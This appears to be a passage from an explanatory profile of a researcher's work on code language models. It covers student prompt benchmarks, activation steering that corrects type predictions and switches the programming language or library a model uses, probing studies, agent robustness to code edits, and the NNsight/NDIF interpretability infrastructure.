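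Guha, Hannah Babe and others turned the students' descriptions into a benchmark, *StudentEval* (2024). It contains 1,749 prompts by 80 students, with many for each problem, whereas most benchmarks have one expert-written prompt per problem. *StudentEval* also showed that a good prompt can fail by chance and mislead the student who wrote it. In the talk, Guha estimated that about a quarter of the prompts on which students gave up were good and would probably have worked on another try.

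Students often blamed their failures on not knowing the right technical words. In *Substance Beats Style* (2024, presented at the NAACL conference in 2025), Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues tested whether this was the cause or whether the prompts lacked necessary information. To test vocabulary, they swapped terms in the students' prompts, such as "set of characters" for "string", and measured how often two Llama models then produced correct code. Replacing nonstandard words with correct ones did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps in the other direction made the results worse, especially those that changed the meaning, such as "print" for "return".

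To test the effect of information, they listed the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem must include. One problem is to write a function, `total_bill`, that adds up a grocery bill. In one test, the customer buys six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each. With 7% sales tax, the expected answer is 15.44.

The program has to multiply each quantity by its price, add the results and apply the tax. That gives 15.4401, so the code fails unless it also rounds to two decimal places. Rounding is one of eight clues for this problem. The others include the structure of the list and the steps of the calculation.

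One student's first description had most of the clues but did not mention rounding. After it failed, the student changed "tax" to "taxes". The next attempt added detail about the list, which was already well explained, and failed in the same way as the first. The student then added one missing clue, deleted another that the model did not need, and gave up. Many other students who reached the same point succeeded by adding an instruction to round.

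Lucchetti and colleagues analyzed 303 such sequences of attempts. When a student's last prompt contained every clue, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. Students who cycled back to an earlier failure eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. Three quarters of the edits in these cycles only reworded existing clues or changed nothing of substance. Most students who escaped a cycle did so by adding a clue or more detail.

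The evidence against vocabulary as the reason prompts fail is stronger than the evidence for missing clues, because the researchers changed the vocabulary experimentally but only observed which clues students included. They also chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of the association between clues and success comes from how they chose them. The success rate of 40% seems inconsistent with their statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", though they attribute most of those successes to special cases, such as function names that reveal the missing information.

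### Benchmarks, teaching and productivity

The student studies bear on Guha's general criticism of benchmarks. He said in 2025 that benchmarks are supposed to show whether a model can do a task, but they only show whether it gives the right answer to one particular prompt. In *More Than a Score* (2025), Guha, Yangtian Zi and Harshitha Menon varied the amount of detail in expert-written prompts. The details that helped most were exact input and output formats, unusual cases and step-by-step breakdowns.

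He has also objected to benchmarks that only specialists can understand. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative, ReasoningWeekly, built from the weekly listener puzzles on the US radio network NPR. The published version has 613 puzzles. In one, the solver must find a foreign greeting whose letters rearrange into the capital of a neighboring country. The answer is "ni hao" and Hanoi.

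In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 61%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 36% and wrote "I give up" on 142 puzzles. Tests of PhD-level science had not shown this gap between the two models. Guha said in Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research tests the capabilities of AI chatbots* that the wrong answers had interested him most.

Guha said at Jane Street that there is probably a good way to use LLMs in teaching, "but I don't think we know how to yet". An instructor who assigns a game of Pac-Man does not need the game itself, and a student who has a model write it may not learn anything. He made an exception for courses about using LLMs, one of which he teaches.

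Guha said that LLMs made him "significantly more productive", but that the benefit to a typical developer was unclear. He cited a controlled study in which LLMs slowed developers down, apparently the 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable coding agents released since.

Guha's group has begun to collect data on how developers use coding agents. AgentPack, a dataset that Guha and four colleagues presented in the Findings of EMNLP 2026, contains 1.8 million code edits that people made with Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Cursor Agent up to early October 2025. The edits are easy to find on GitHub because the agents usually sign them. They tend to have fuller explanations than edits by people alone. Models trained on them outperformed models trained on earlier collections of human edits.

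## What has he contributed to understanding the inside of these models?

When a code LLM gives a wrong answer, it may lack the ability to do the task, or it may have the ability and fail to use it on that prompt. Benchmark scores don't show which. In much of his work on the inside of models, Guha tries to tell the two apart, mainly using activation steering and working with Francesca Lucchetti, one of his graduate students.

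### How activation steering works

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers that each change it, and the model uses the final list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The lists that the layers produce are the model's activations. The small Qwen model that Guha used in his Jane Street talk has 36 layers and about 2,000 numbers in each list.

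Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. The model itself stays as it was. To find a vector, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations of each set at a given layer, and subtract one average from the other:

```
vector         = average(successes) - average(failures)
new activation = old activation + strength × vector
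```

Suppose each list had only two numbers. Two prompts the model handles correctly give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two prompts it gets wrong give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The vector is (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). If a new failing prompt gives (2, 4), adding the vector at strength 1 turns it into (5, 3), close to the average for the successes. The remaining layers then continue from (5, 3). The arithmetic doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so researchers have to run the model to check.

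### Correcting mispredicted types

Guha and Ming-Ho Yee had earlier measured whether predicted types pass the type checker. With Lucchetti, Guha investigated why models predict the wrong types. Lucchetti and Guha (2024) reported results for two StarCoderBase models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The published version, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2025), adds Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B.

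In each task, the model fills in one missing type annotation:

```
def is_palindrome(s: ____):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The answer is `str`, Python's type for strings, as we can tell from the function's body, which converts `s` to lower case. But a model could also guess this from the name, since programmers often call strings `s`.

Lucchetti and Guha therefore built cases in which such surface cues mislead the model. They took real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker and collected annotations that the model predicted correctly. They then made random semantics-preserving edits, one after another, until the prediction went wrong. An edit could rename a function's argument, delete another annotation, rename a program-defined type, or give a built-in type a new name. In one 70-line Python program, just renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` changed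 the model's prediction from the correct `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type.

For each model, they computed steering vectors from hundreds of such pairs, using the activations at the last token before the missing type. They tested the vectors on sets of 100 other tasks that the model had failed, so its score without steering was zero.

Steering worked best in the later middle layers, and adding vectors to five adjacent layers worked better than adding them to one or three. It corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript mispredictions, depending on the model, when all kinds of edits were mixed together, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. These results are for the best-performing layers, so they probably overstate how well the method works a little.

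Adding any vector disturbs a model, which might then predict the right type by chance. Lucchetti and Guha tested for this by steering with random vectors, which did much worse overall. The table shows exact figures from the 2024 version for the percentage of mispredictions corrected in the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, using a vector computed from the same language, one from the other language, and a random one.

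| Edits | Python: same | Python: other | Python: random | TypeScript: same | TypeScript: other | TypeScript: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

The result for renamed types is hard to explain as noise. The result for renamed variables in TypeScript is easier to explain that way, since the computed vector corrected 29% of errors and a random one corrected 26%. The gap was wider in the 7-billion-parameter model, at 26% against 9%, but steering still left about three quarters of those errors in place. The method did worst on misleading variable names, which were the study's opening example of how a model might go wrong.

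They also tried the usual remedy of putting examples in the prompt, but two solved examples of edited programs almost always helped less than steering. In the 2024 version, they trained the smaller StarCoderBase on Python programs with renamed types, and it reached about the same accuracy as steering within one pass through the data. That comparison covers only the kind of edit that steering handles best.

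Some of the remaining errors were types that the type checker would accept. For example, a model may predict `any`, or `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`, which doesn't match the expected answer but may still pass the checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edits, steering corrected fewer predictions when more of the original mispredictions already passed the checker (a correlation of −0.69). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the steering vectors help a model find a valid type but don't make its types more precise.

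### Is there a shared mechanism?

Lucchetti and Guha go further and argue that the models have learned a robust mechanism for predicting types and that the edits stop it from activating. The best evidence is that they add the same vector in every task. No type is the answer to more than four of the 100 tasks in a test set, so the vector can't be supplying the answers. The edited model must still be able to work out or remember each type.

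The original files were in the training data of most of the models, so a steered model might partly recognize an edited file and recall its annotation. Repeating the experiment on new programs that no model had seen would test this.

Lucchetti and Guha also argue that vectors computed from one language work on the other. In the published version, TypeScript vectors corrected Python mispredictions in Qwen 2.5 Coder about as well as Python vectors did, and they report similar results for the other models. Guha said in the talk that this strongly suggests "some sort of shared representation of type". The earlier figures are more mixed. Transfer is almost complete for renamed types, but with all edits combined, Python vectors score 34% on TypeScript, compared with 51% for TypeScript vectors.

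Transfer shows that a vector captures more than the syntax of one language, but it doesn't show that the vector represents types. The researchers used the same kinds of edits in both languages, so the vectors may partly encode the difference between ordinary code and code with strange names. The 2024 version proposes that the edited prompts stop the model from recognizing that its task is to predict a type. A vector that restored this recognition could work in both languages even if the model handled Python and TypeScript types separately.

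An audience member at Jane Street asked whether Guha and his colleagues had tried subtracting the vector instead of adding it. Guha said they hadn't, though "it would be funny to try to introduce type errors". That test would be useful, because adding the vector shows only that this direction can correct a wrong prediction. If subtracting it when the model was already predicting correctly caused type errors, and subtracting a random vector of the same size did not, that would be evidence that correct predictions normally depend on this direction.

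Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), two researchers in Amsterdam, have since looked for type information by another method. In *TypeProbe*, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They used generated programs in Java and Python, with different random names in each language. They trained one probe on Python code without annotations to identify which of eight types a function's argument had, then tested it on Java. They scored each probe by how far it beat one trained on random labels, with a maximum of 87.5 points. The Python probe scored 73 points on Java in the model SantaCoder and 47 in CodeLlama.

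This supports the idea of a shared representation of types, and it adds a third language. It also shows how fragile the representation can be. When Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables names that stated the wrong type, those scores fell to 53 and 28. Predicting the type of a function's result was harder, and in CodeLlama a probe trained on Java scored only 4 points on unannotated Python. As they acknowledge, a probe can't show that the model uses the information it finds. Steering does change the model's output, but leaves open what the vector represents, so the two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses. (They thank Lucchetti for feedback, so the work is not wholly separate.)

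The type-prediction study doesn't show how often such edits mislead a model in practice, because Lucchetti and Guha kept editing until the model failed. The models they used also had at most 7 billion parameters. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models working as coding agents, which search a whole codebase and fix a reported bug. For each of 54 real bugs, they ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 altered versions. Their edits included renaming variables, reordering conditions and adding dead code.

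The agents fixed fewer bugs after the edits in 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three bugs accounted for about two thirds of it. Costs rose more widely, by up to 22.9% on the bugs that agents still fixed. Some failures occurred because dead code containing words from the bug report cluttered the agent's searches. One agent noticed the edits in the project's history and undid them before making its final changes.

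So such edits still mislead agents, but far less than the constructed cases might suggest. The comparison is loose because Mahmud and colleagues replaced variable names with synonyms, a milder change than using `__tmp0`, and didn't test type prediction.

### Steering a model from Python to OCaml

In the Jane Street talk, Guha used steering to change the programming language a model writes in. He gave the small Qwen model about 150 simple problems in two versions, one asking for an OCaml program and the other for a Python program. He recorded the activations for the last five tokens of each prompt, which only mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. These tokens are identical in every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from the text before them.

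When he plotted the activations in two dimensions, the OCaml and Python prompts overlapped in the first layer and separated in later ones. He then subtracted the Python average from the OCaml average and added the difference at every layer. This made the model write OCaml instead of its usual Python for problems that named no language. He showed only a handful of outputs, so this was more a demonstration than a measurement. When asked what the separation meant, he said the model was internally "just classification".

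This was also the model whose OCaml score had risen from 10% to 17% with training. To examine what the training had added, Guha took the model as it was before that training and computed a vector from OCaml problems it had failed to ones it had solved. Steering with this vector produced part of the gain, and he argued that this part could not be new knowledge, because adding a vector teaches the model nothing. Telling the model in the prompt that Jane Street's own libraries were not installed also helped. OCaml has in effect two dialects, one of which relies on those libraries.

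He concluded that the training was worthwhile but achieved less than the raw scores implied. The reasoning is sound, and few reports of training gains include such a baseline. But the experiment was small, and he didn't describe a separate set of test problems for the vector.

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied this kind of steering more systematically. Md Mahbubur Rahman is at Iowa State University and Harshitha Menon at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They tested CodeGemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five choices:

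- Python or C++
- PyTorch or TensorFlow, for machine learning
- NumPy or CuPy, for numerical work
- Matplotlib or Seaborn, for charts
- C++'s standard library or Boost

For each choice, they used half of the prompts to pick the best layer and the other half for testing. Without steering, prompts that named neither option mostly produced the more common one, such as Python or NumPy. Steering moved all three models towards whichever option the researchers chose. Its control over the choice was often almost complete in CodeGemma and weaker in Llama. Rare options such as Boost and CuPy were harder to induce. Steering often worked even when the prompt asked for the other option, although less reliably.

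They also varied the strength of the vector from 1 to 4.5 when steering CodeGemma between the two chart libraries. Stronger steering gave more control, but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete. In the toy example, a strength of 3 would move (2, 4) to (11, 1), far beyond any of the successes.

Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge which language or library each output used, and they did not run the code. Their results therefore show that steering controls the choice, but not that the steered programs work. The researchers also did not compare their steering vectors with random ones. This matters less here than in the type study, because a random vector would be unlikely to push a model towards PyTorch in one experiment and TensorFlow in the next.

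### NNsight and NDIF

These experiments need access to a model's activations, which ordinary commercial services don't provide. Researchers can download open models, but running the largest takes many expensive processors. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the inside of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the best open models did far better. They attribute this both to cost and to the engineering work of splitting a large model across machines and fitting the experiment's code into it. In his talk, Guha mentioned only the expense of hosting large models oneself.

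NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing activations. In simplified form, an experiment looks like this:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    layer16.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = model.output.save()
```

This sets three of the numbers inside layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model continue with a word like "lie". NNsight records the indented lines as an intervention graph instead of letting Python run them immediately. Each node in the graph is an operation, and each arrow carries a value from one operation to the next. Some arrows bring values from the model into the experiment, and others put changed values back. The graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't change a step of the model's computation using a value that depends on that step.

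Because the graph is data, NNsight can send it to another computer. Setting `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF runs the model, carries out the recorded operations at the right points, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. It does not permanently alter the model, so many researchers can share one copy. Garçon, an earlier internal system at Anthropic, let researchers run arbitrary code, so sharing was unsafe and each user needed a separate copy.

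Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a dedicated machine, using models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A dedicated machine has to load the model first, which takes longer for larger models. NDIF has already loaded it, but adds a roughly constant communication delay. In their tests, NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. It also clearly outperformed Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, because Petals has to send activations across the network whenever a researcher wants to change them. On a researcher's own machine, NNsight was about as fast as competing libraries.

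The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the project $9 million in 2024. David Bau of Northeastern leads it, and Guha is one of four co-principal investigators, with Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley and Byron Wallace. Guha is also one of the paper's 20 authors. In the talk, he described NNsight and NDIF as "another project that is developed at Northeastern" and spoke mainly as a user. He and Lucchetti used them in the type-prediction study, and he used NNsight for the OCaml demonstration.

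By the time of that talk, in 2025, researchers in the US could use NDIF to query models as large as the Llama model with about 400 billion parameters. NDIF runs mainly on DeltaAI, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It can't expose the internals of proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which include the strongest commercial systems, unless their owners adopt it.

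### Why study code, and what could go wrong

Guha said at Jane Street that most interpretability research misses an opportunity by ignoring programming. Researchers can edit a program without changing what it does, run the code a model writes, and check its types automatically. Prose offers nothing comparable, since even a careful paraphrase may change the meaning. The type-prediction study supports his view, because its failing cases depend on edits that provably leave the right answer unchanged. The 2026 steering paper makes less use of this advantage, because it relied on a language model's judgment where it could have run the programs.

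His published remarks on risk are mostly joint statements about unreliable or misused models. Lucchetti and Guha write that as developers come to depend on LLMs, model errors "could compromise the security of entire systems", which they give as a reason to find out whether models approach programming in a principled way. Rahman and colleagues note that steering could also serve harmful purposes. The NNsight paper, which has 20 authors, warns that greater access to a model's internals could help people exploit its weaknesses. The Jane Street talk does not discuss AI safety or governance.
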